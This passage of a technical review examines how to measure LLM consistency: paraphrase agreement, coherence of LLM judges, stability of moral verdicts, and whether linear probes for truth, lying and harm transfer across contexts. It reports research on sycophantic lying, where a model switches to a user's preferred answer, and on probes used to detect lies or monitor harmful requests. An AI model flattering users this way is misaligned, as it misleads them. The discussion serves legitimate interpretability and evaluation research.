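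The subtraction makes a very noisy model look stable. If a model always answers "true" to one wording and "false" to the other, it agrees with itself 100% of the time within a wording and 0% across wordings, a difference of 100 points. If half of its answers are replaced with coin flips, the probabilities of "true" become 0.75 and 0.25. Agreement is then 62.5% within a wording and 37.5% across wordings, so the difference falls to 25 points. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of their tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five.

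Whether the prompt or repeated sampling accounts for more of the variation depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. Refusals need separate treatment. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one prompt ten times to estimate noise, and marks the result as undefined if there are fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that keeps refusing doesn't count as perfectly stable.

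### Results for newer models

Wording still affects newer models, though simple paraphrases often have little effect. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the worst paraphrased version, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The drop was 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. Typos and spacing errors caused larger drops, 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. An LLM wrote the paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues note may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. They also ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound.

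Near-perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but their consistency across reformulations was 86.6% and 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but did not improve GPT-5.4's. Many of these reformulations changed the logical form of the question, which is a harder test than paraphrasing. For most of the models, switching to the passive voice caused the least inconsistency.

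Results on open-ended questions depend on what researchers score. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared 30 repeats of each prompt about bird flu with five reformulations, and found that both models' answers kept much the same meaning across repeats and reformulations. This suggests that the general message is stable, but two long answers can be similar overall and still differ on an important detail.

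Scores on creative tasks are less stable. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored the novelty of the result. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original wording and 6.57 when the prompt asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". It beat Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original wording, 4.26 to 3.20, but lost, 4.50 to 5.07, when the prompt stated that the creature had "evolved" there. Each average comes from only ten responses, so sampling noise may explain part of the reversal.

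## Scoring logical coherence and agreement between judgments

Agreement across paraphrases shows whether a model gives the same answer to the same question. Its answers to different but logically related questions should also be consistent. A model that calls a request harmful should deny that the request is harmless. If it considers arson worse than burglary and burglary worse than forgery, it should consider arson worse than forgery. Researchers can check these relations without an answer key, which helps with concepts like harm, where people disagree about the right answers. The checks apply Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard to a model's answers instead of its hidden states.

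### Negation, order and transitivity

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, combined three such checks into one test of preferences. The model compares items two at a time. Let $M(a,b)$ be the request that it picks as more harmful when $a$ comes first, and $L(a,b)$ the one it picks as less harmful. If the requests form $N$ pairs, the scores for order invariance and negation are

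$$s_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs } \{a,b\}} \mathbb{1}[M(a,b) = M(b,a)]$$

$$s_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbb{1}[L(a,b) \neq M(a,b)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first score is the share of pairs for which swapping the requests leaves the choice unchanged. The second is the share of comparisons in which the model picks different requests as more and less harmful. If the model judges one claim at a time, the negation score is the share of claims for which it affirms exactly one of the claim and its negation. Coin flips would average 50% on all of these.

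Testing transitivity requires at least three items. If a model ranks arson above burglary, burglary above forgery and forgery above arson, its choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Three comparisons with two possible results each have eight outcomes. Six match a ranking and two are cycles, so random choices will be transitive on 75% of triples on average. A score of 80% is therefore only five percentage points above chance.

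Chance falls quickly with more items. A set of $K$ items has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and $K!$ possible rankings, so the chance of avoiding every cycle is

$$\frac{K!}{2^{K(K-1)/2}}$$

For five items this is 120/1,024, or about 12%. Liu and colleagues give the number of possible outcomes as $2^K$, but that would be 32 for five items, fewer than the 120 rankings. Their transitivity score is the share of sampled sets of $K$ items that contain no cycle.

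They tested ten models on three tasks. The table shows some of the results for choosing the more coherent of two summaries, next to two judges that understand nothing:

| Judge | Transitive sets of five | Order invariance | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | 87.8% | 52.8% | 74.1% |
| Coin flips | 12% | 50% | 50% |
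| Always picks the first item | 100%, if each pair has a fixed order | 0% | 0% |

Mistral-7B has the best transitivity of the three models but does little better than chance on negation. A preference for whichever summary comes first could explain part of this. If the researcher always presents the items in the same order, a judge that always picks the first one will be perfectly transitive, because it ranks the items by their place in the list. Transitivity scores are therefore hard to interpret without the order score.

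A cycle doesn't prove that the model lacks a stable ranking, because occasional slips also produce cycles. Suppose a judge has a perfect ranking of three requests but picks the wrong one with probability $e$ in each comparison. A cycle arises if only the comparison between the top and bottom requests goes wrong, or if only that one goes right:

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

If a model has a consistent ranking but each choice has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, on average 9% of triples will form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A). Liu and colleagues found that models with more transitive choices also gave the same answers more often when runs were repeated, which fits the explanation that cycles come from random slips. A researcher can remove much of this noise by repeating each comparison and counting cycles among the majority choices.

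In tests by Liu and colleagues, reasoning before each answer generally lowered transitivity. Gemma-2-9B's score on the summaries fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. They suggest that reasoning may lead the model to apply a slightly different standard to each pair.

### Violation rates in LLM judges

Much of the recent work on these scores concerns LLM judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models choose between long answers to questions and looked for cycles among three answers. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They don't report how many triples these rates come from. They treat a triple as untestable if the first two comparisons rule out a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, but in 50% if the rates exclude the untestable ones, because two of the four remaining outcomes are cycles. All three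 models did much better than either baseline.

A low violation rate is weak evidence that the judge applies the intended concept. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 69% of the test pairs, and it chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 disagreements. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have no cycles and would pass the order test. Likewise, a model that ranked requests by their number of violent words could be perfectly coherent.

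Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, allow ties. For each of 650 questions, 13 LLMs compared six answers in all 15 pairs, once in each order. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ beats answer $j$ when $i$ comes first, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the verdict depends on the order:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}]$$

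The second measure, Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A cycle of three answers with no order flips requires two changes, because breaking the cycle means reversing the verdict on one pair in both orders.

| Judge | IPI, answers from six models | IPI, answers from one model | TOV, answers from one model |
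|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 |

The judges were much less stable when all six answers came from the same model and so were closer in quality. According to the paper's abstract, both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but GPT-5-Chat's figure is much higher. TOV adds less to IPI than it seems to, because every order flip requires at least one change, which makes TOV at least 15 times IPI. For GPT-5-Chat, order flips account for at least 6.54 of the 6.70 changes. A better measure of whether a judge has a coherent ranking, apart from its sensitivity to order, is how far TOV exceeds 15 times IPI.

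People are inconsistent on this task too. Twenty graduate students had an IPI of 33.2% on a sample of the harder comparisons. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so this figure includes disagreement between people and cannot be compared directly with a single model's IPI.

Feng and colleagues also asked models to write a list of criteria once per question and apply it to every pair. This lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, which supports the idea that models otherwise change their standard between comparisons. Including a definition of harm in the prompt might also make judgments about harm more stable, but the test would then measure how well the model applies the researcher's definition, which may differ from the concept the model uses without one.

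### Scores that conflict with choices

A judge can also contradict itself by giving one answer the higher score and then choosing the other in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured this with a conflict ratio. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the scores of two answers, and $C$ is 1 if the judge prefers $x$, −1 if it prefers $y$ and 0 for a tie, a pair counts as a conflict when

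$$(S_x > S_y \text{ and } C \le 0) \ \text{ or } \ (S_x < S_y \text{ and } C \ge 0) \ \text{ or } \ (S_x = S_y \text{ and } C \neq 0)$$

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs were conflicts. A pair counts as a conflict even if the judge gives both answers 4 out of 5 and then prefers one of them, although a five-point scale may be too coarse to record the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for scores on a finer scale and average them, weighting each score by its probability. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and the other a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. This method reduced conflicts to 14.89%, so coarse scores explain some of the conflicts but probably not most of them.

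They also found transitivity violations in 15.22% of sets of answers. Most came from ties, for example when a judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. This isn't always irrational. A judge may not notice the small difference in harm between a first and second request, or between the second and a third, but still notice the larger difference between the first and third. Some of these violations also result from order flips, because the standard procedure they tested records a tie whenever swapping the answers changes the verdict. A method that combined the judge's probabilities across both orders reduced the rate to 4.40%.

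Feng and colleagues likewise compared direct scores with choices. For GPT-5-Chat, the two agreed on 77.7% of the easier pairs and 41.5% of the harder ones. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was the least sensitive to order, agreement was only 68.5% and 32.5%. A judge can therefore be fairly stable within one format and still give conflicting judgments across formats.

### The same case in four formats

For harm, a researcher can compare at least four kinds of judgment:

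| Format | What the model receives | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How harmful is this request, from 1 to 7?" | The researcher has to choose a cut-off for "harmful" before seeing the results |
| Forced choice | "Is this request harmful or harmless?" | The model cannot answer that it depends |
| Free text | "What do you think of this request?" | A person or another LLM has to classify the reply |
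| Applied decision | The request itself | A refusal also depends on the model's instructions and its developer's rules |

After converting every answer into the same categories, the researcher can calculate pairwise agreement between formats the same way as between wordings, including the correction for chance.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared forced choice with free text. Their cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assigned fault to the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers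 set a model's general instructions, changed 22.5%. Leaving out the instructions and sending only the post changed 55.0%.

Some of that 55% comes from converting free-text replies into categories. Two people who classified a sample of these replies chose the same category for only 66.1% of them, although they agreed on whether the narrator was at fault at all for 88.7%. Also, 21.0% of the free-text replies gave no verdict, and offering advice without assigning blame doesn't contradict a verdict the model gives when asked for one. But the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and unclear classification probably doesn't explain all of that drop. Using only one of these formats would give a misleading picture of how harshly these models judge people.

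These comparisons all concern stated judgments. Comparing a stated judgment with a decision requires a looser standard, because a model can judge an answer slightly harmful and still give it without contradicting itself. The researcher can instead check whether the model refuses more often as its own harm rating rises.

### Moral verdicts under rewording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether rewording a post changes the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited 2,939 posts in 11 ways, and the four models judged each version. Surface edits, such as a changed location or a remark about the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%, and sentences meant to make the narrator look better or worse altered 10.8%.

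They conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, because the models gave differing verdicts on 4–13% of posts when they judged the unedited post three times. This comparison probably understates the effect of the edits, because the noise figure counts a post if any of three runs differs, but each edited post has only one chance to differ. Even so, surface edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while its repeated runs differed on only 3.9% of posts, so the edits may well have a small but real effect.

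The larger effect of point of view is also hard to interpret, because the edits changed more than the point of view. One version removed the forum's slang and asked "Am I at fault?", and another called the narrator "the main person". The paper describes evaluation prompts tailored to each format in one place and identical instructions in another. If the instructions did change, they could account for some of the flips, since changing the instructions alone altered over 20% of verdicts. Across all the edits, verdicts that no one was at fault were also much less stable, changing 54.0% of the time compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

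*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports much greater stability. Madur gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off (or at a minimum, for one model). In both modes, each model gave the same verdict to both versions in 90–100% of paraphrase pairs, but there were only ten pairs. A model with a true agreement rate of 80% would still have a 38% chance of agreeing on at least nine. The result is encouraging, but it can't rule out a fair amount of sensitivity to wording.

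Turning on reasoning changed the verdict in 1–9% of scenarios, depending on the model. It changed the ethical framework the model named as its basis, such as utilitarian or deontological, in 9–19%. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the rationale more often than the verdict. Noise could explain much of the difference, because across three identical runs the named framework varied in 4–22% of scenarios and the verdict in 0–7%. The framework may also have varied more because models had six frameworks to choose from and only two verdicts.

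### When a changed verdict is justified

A verdict should change if the new wording adds a morally relevant fact. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) uses a test that doesn't separate rewordings that add such a fact from those that don't. It reports contradiction rates of up to 78% in three small models. The 78% is 7 of 9 pairs of responses, all about one scenario, in which someone tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Across all the scenarios, the paper's tables add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

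Their prompts differ in more than framing, which was the only intended difference. One prompt about the mother says that lying to her violates a universal duty, then asks "Is this morally correct?". Another asks the same question after saying that telling her the truth would put a rule above protecting a vulnerable person. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent model should usually give different answers. Each prompt also supplies its own argument, which a reasonable judge might take into account.

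The scoring is questionable too. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the responses into logical formulas and looked for conflicts. In their example, the choice depends on motives and consequences according to one response, and on weighing honesty against harm according to another. They counted this as an inconsistency because the formulas didn't match exactly, but a person could easily hold both views.

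Van Nuenen and Sachdeva handle this better by separating edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that add to it. A researcher might classify some of their edits as follows:

| Edit | Does it add moral information? | Verdicts changed by this type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | No | 8.1% |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Yes, it reveals a pattern | 12.1% |
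| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Arguably, if those people knew the situation | 11.6% |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Arguably, since it may suggest a lack of remorse | 11.0% |
| The same events in the third person | It isn't supposed to | 27.3% |

Changing the point of view has the largest effect of any edit, although it supposedly adds nothing to the post. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change in point of view can affect how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem to each other. A narrator who reports her own bad behaviour is also confessing to it, and the third-person version may not show this. The reported 24.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit on unjustified changes in judgment due to point of view.

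The researcher has to classify the edits before the model answers, starting from the definition of the concept. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse every change in the answers by finding some new information in the edit. Under the definition of harm suggested earlier, it matters who owns the house and whether the method works, but not whether the request is a question or an order. The researcher can then mark each edit as preserving the case, adding to it or unclear, and predict the direction of any justified change.

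People who see only one version of each case can check these labels. Irrelevant framing may sway their verdicts as well as the model's, so the researcher should also ask them factual questions, such as whether the narrator meant to cause offence or whether the person at the back door lives there. If the answers differ between versions, the edit has changed the case and a new verdict may be justified.

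The two kinds of edit then need separate scores. The score is the share of verdicts that stay the same for edits that preserve the case, and the share that move in the predicted direction for edits that add to it. In the harm design, each harmful scenario has a harmless partner to test whether the verdict moves as predicted. A model that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score on the first kind of edit and zero on the second.

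## Testing whether a probe transfers across contexts

The scores so far describe a model's answers. A probe transfer test checks whether the model also encodes a concept in the same way across contexts. A researcher fits a probe in one context and tests it in another without refitting it.

### The transfer matrix

With the five wordings of the harm design as contexts, the procedure is:

1. Choose which layer and token to read, without looking at any results on the test wording.
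2. Fit the probe to 80 scenario pairs in one wording (160 requests).
3. Freeze the weights, the threshold and any averages used to rescale the hidden states.
4. Score the other 20 pairs in both the training wording and the test wording.
5. Repeat this for every combination of wordings, and enter the results in a table with a row for each training wording and a column for each test wording.

The five diagonal cells hold the home scores, and the other 20 hold the transfer scores. Every cell uses the same 20 scenario pairs, so harder scenarios can't explain why a transfer score is lower than a home score.

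The home score is a poor way to choose a layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted truth probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 8 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4–10 they got nearly every negated statement backwards, with an AUROC close to 0, while in the middle layers they classified negated statements well. A researcher who chose layer 8 for its home score would have concluded that the model doesn't encode truth consistently. It is better to compare layers by how well probes transfer among the training contexts, which would be the other four wordings if, for example, stories are the test.

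### Margins, reversals and thresholds

The retained margin is the share of a probe's advantage over guessing that survives the move to a new context:

$$\text{retained margin} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{away}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{home}} - 0.5}$$

A probe that scores 0.95 in the context it was trained on and 0.80 in a new context retains 67% of its advantage over chance (0.30/0.45). Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 would give 84%, which overstates the transfer because even a useless probe scores 0.5.

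A low retained margin may only mean that the test context is hard. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to statements that count two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored nearly 1.0 on statements of this kind and about 0.6 on lists of five cities, so it retained 20% of its margin. A probe fitted to the five-city lists scored about 0.75 on them, so the transferred probe achieved 40% (0.10/0.25) of that probe's margin. The model may not have counted the cities, in which case its hidden states would contain little information about whether the statement is true. Researchers should therefore also report the home score for the test context.

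An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the hidden states contain the information but the probe's signal is reversed, as in the toy example of the burglary stories. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.20, changing the sign of every score would give 0.80. Small deviations from 0.5 mean little. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless test requests, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.09, so a result of 0.42 could easily be chance.

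A probe can also keep a high AUROC while its threshold fails. Suppose harmful orders score 2 and harmless ones −2, with the threshold at 0. If every score is 5 points higher for stories, harmful stories score 7 and harmless ones 3. The AUROC is still 1.0, because every harmful story outscores every harmless one, but the probe labels all of them harmful. The probe therefore succeeds as a test of how the model encodes harm but fails as a monitor, because it would block harmless stories. Correcting the threshold requires some labelled stories. Reporting both the AUROC and the accuracy at the frozen threshold covers both uses.

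### Transfer in three small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured retained margins using accuracy instead of AUROC. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The probes read the last token of a question, before the model has answered, and predict whether the answer will be correct, which is a different concept from whether a statement in the prompt is true. Kazei fitted probes to each of three sets of factual questions, ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA, and tested them on the other two.

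| Model | Average margin at home | Average margin away | Retained | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |

The figure for Gemma, which looks like a reversed signal, comes from only two of the six transfers, both to PopQA. The other four beat guessing by 8.3 points on average. In the worst case, the probe was right on 38.3% of PopQA, where always guessing the more common label would have scored 80.2%. Either a reversed direction or a misplaced threshold could cause a score this low, since Kazei froze the threshold and the rescaling along with the weights. The AUROC of these transfers would show which it was.

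Llama's 81% is also hard to interpret, because Kazei counts a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. On ConfabQA, Llama refused about 92% of the questions it failed. A probe that detected only upcoming refusals would therefore be right on about 94% of the dataset, almost exactly as often as the probes from PopQA (94.0%) and TriviaQA (93.8%). When Kazei excluded refusals from the tests within PopQA and within TriviaQA, the probes kept about 83% of their advantage over classifiers that use only the question. But the transfer test included refusals, so some of the 81% may reflect a consistent encoding of refusal instead of correctness.

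### Truth and lies in Llama-3.3-70B

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, filled a transfer matrix for truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five types of truth and two types of lying:

| Context | Example | What counts as false or a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | A false statement |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | A false statement |
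| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | A false statement |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | A statement that is false in the story |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information | A mistaken moral verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | The model adopts the answer that a user prefers | An answer that differs from the model's original one |
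| Expectation-inverted lying | The model makes a statement while pretending to be dishonest | A true statement |

For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, first without context and then with a short biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. The results were similar when they used only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

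The probe for each of the seven contexts scored above 0.95 in that context. The probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to each other's contexts. For example, the probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and the probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the types of truth. A single probe fitted to all seven contexts together did about as well in each context as the best probe fitted to just one.

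Ying and colleagues chose the layer by how well probes transferred among the types of truth, so the scores within that group are probably slightly inflated. They did not use the two lying datasets to choose the layer, which could have lowered the scores on those datasets. However, transfer from truth to sycophantic lying was also weak at the other layers they tested.

The weak transfer to sycophantic lying seems to result partly from post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into a chat model. Probes fitted to the non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in encoding may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their evidence is thin because it shows only that the encoding and the behaviour both changed. In the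 Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights, so it depends somewhat on how the probe is fitted.

### Shared directions that a probe misses

Earlier researchers had taken failed transfer as evidence that a model has several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues object that the contexts may share a direction that the probe didn't find. Negation provides a simple example. Suppose that the first number in a hidden state marks whether a statement is true, and the second marks whether the city and country belong together:

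| Statement | Hidden state | Score with $w = (1, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | +5 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | +3 |

The two numbers always agree in affirmative statements, so a probe fitted only to those statements uses both numbers and gives more weight to the larger one. It then gets every negated statement wrong, with an AUROC of 0, even though $w = (1, 0)$ would classify all four statements correctly. A probe fitted to both affirmative and negated statements would find this direction.

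Something similar probably happens in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the stable one for about 9%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the stable direction accounted for more than the reversing one.

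Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models encode truth more consistently. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and the AUROC on new statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes therefore rely on what the model learned in training to separate true from false statements.

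The trend across models is plausible, but the test has two weaknesses. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even 0.51. They count both 0.49 and 0.02 as failures, although 0.02 would show an almost perfect signal, reversed by negation. They also test only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the model's chat version. Testing a later layer might have turned some of the failures into successes.

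### Labels that change meaning

Transfer can also fail because the label means different things in the two datasets. In expectation-inverted lying, a true statement counts as a lie because the user asked the model to play a dishonest person. The probe fitted to this dataset learned to flag true statements, so we should expect it to do badly on ordinary facts. If we score it by literal truth instead, its AUROC on the types of truth becomes 0.72. The probe evidently learned some of the usual truth signal, but the reversed labels made it score below chance.

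In the other direction, the probes fitted to ordinary truth scored an AUROC of about 0.55 when the model played a dishonest person, so they tracked neither literal truth nor honesty towards the user. Reversed labels don't explain this failure, because probes that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0.

Even within one dataset, the definition of truth affects the probe. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to separate true from not-true statements in 16 models. They then changed how they labelled statements that are neither true nor false, and measured how far each probe's decision boundary moved. It moved most for statements about things the models had probably never encountered in training, and less for claims from well-known fiction. Two researchers who label unfamiliar claims differently could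 therefore get different probes from the same model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of label change to both probes and models' stated judgments, so the encoding and the behaviour can be compared directly.

Changing the prompt can change what a probe detects even if the labels stay the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Probes fitted to the bare statements often did much worse on the questions, especially for arithmetic. But when both training and testing used the question format, probes fitted to equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, which they hadn't done with bare statements.

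One explanation is that the question leads the model to represent correctness more uniformly. But at the final token the model is also about to answer "yes" or "no", and a probe that detects the upcoming answer would transfer from sums to cities just as well. To rule out this second explanation, a researcher could ask "Is the following incorrect?" for half of the items, just as the harm design uses negated claims.

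### What a jointly fitted probe can prove

A probe fitted to all contexts together can succeed even if they share no encoding. Suppose true and false facts differ only in the first number of the hidden state, with true facts at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). Answers in a sycophancy test differ only in the second, with honest answers at (0, 1) and lies at (0, −1). A probe fitted to facts has $w = (1, 0)$ and gives every answer in the sycophancy test a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe fitted to both has $w = (1, 1)$ and classifies everything correctly, but it is only the sum of two separate detectors. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can combine many separate detectors in this way.

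Success in joint training therefore shows that one linear rule can cover all the tested contexts, which is already useful for monitoring. To show that the contexts share an encoding, a researcher should train the probe without one context and then test it on that context. A probe that relies on a shared direction should still work, while one that combines separate detectors for each context will generally fail. In the example, the probe would give every item a score of 0 in a third context that varied only along a third number.

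The joint probe in the Spectrum paper hasn't passed this stricter test, because its training data included examples from every context. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, a 2024 paper that Ying and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Probes fitted to one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, but probes fitted to more than 40 varied datasets generalised well. This fits the idea that varied training data helps a probe find a shared direction and ignore those specific to one dataset. If even these broadly trained probes failed on new contexts, that would be some evidence that no shared linear direction exists, though it wouldn't settle the matter, since the probe might need still more varied data or a nonlinear rule.

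Ying and colleagues propose that both general and specific directions exist, with others in between that cover only some contexts. They support this with erasure, which removes a direction from the hidden states so that a new probe has to find another one. The first direction they fitted to all contexts classified 85% to 100% of items correctly, depending on the context. After they removed this and other shared directions, each context still had directions that worked well in that context but barely better than guessing in the others. This is good evidence for specific directions. The general ones could still be sums of specific ones, as in the example above, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge this.

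They raised it because of a steering experiment on Llama-8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They pushed the hidden states along a truth direction and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

Most of the 14 context-specific directions increased the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers, with a mean change of +0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% on average with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

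This suggests that the model may not use the general direction when it answers factual questions. But the effects were small and rarely changed a wrong answer into a right one, so it would help to compare them with the effects of equally large pushes in random directions. The comparison also favoured the specific directions, because several came from datasets of facts and the test used factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt performance even more than the general one. Whether a direction comes from a relevant context may therefore matter more than whether it is general or specific.

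### Irrelevant text that moves the scores

A good transfer score can hide unstable scores on individual items. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, examined how a truth probe's output for a hypothesis changes when another sentence comes before it. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" should raise the probability that New York's shortest days are in December. A string of random characters should not. They therefore compared the effect of an irrelevant premise $q'$ with that of the relevant premise $q$:

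$$\text{error} = \frac{|\,p(h; q') - p(h)\,|}{|\,p(h; q) - p(h)\,|}$$

where $p(h)$ is the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone. The error is 0 if irrelevant text has no effect and 1 if it has as large an effect as the relevant premise.

One of their probes for Llama-2-7B, fitted to school science statements without premises, classified hypotheses with 92% accuracy when relevant premises were present. By the usual standard, it transferred very well. But irrelevant text moved its output almost as much as relevant text did, with an error of 0.89 for random characters and 0.85 for unrelated premises.

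Fitting the probe to examples with premises lowered the two errors to 0.43 and 0.56. Much of this improvement may come from the denominator, because relevant premises had a larger effect on the new probe. A rough calculation from the average probabilities suggests that an unrelated premise still moved the probe's output by about 0.2. Schouten and colleagues leave open whether the probes or the models cause the problem. They found it with several probing methods, so a flaw in any one method is a less likely explanation.

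For the harm design, a researcher could put an unrelated sentence before each request and measure how much the probe's score changes. If it changes nearly as much as it does when the door belongs to the neighbours instead of the user, the encoding is less stable than the AUROC suggests.

### Comparing the directions themselves

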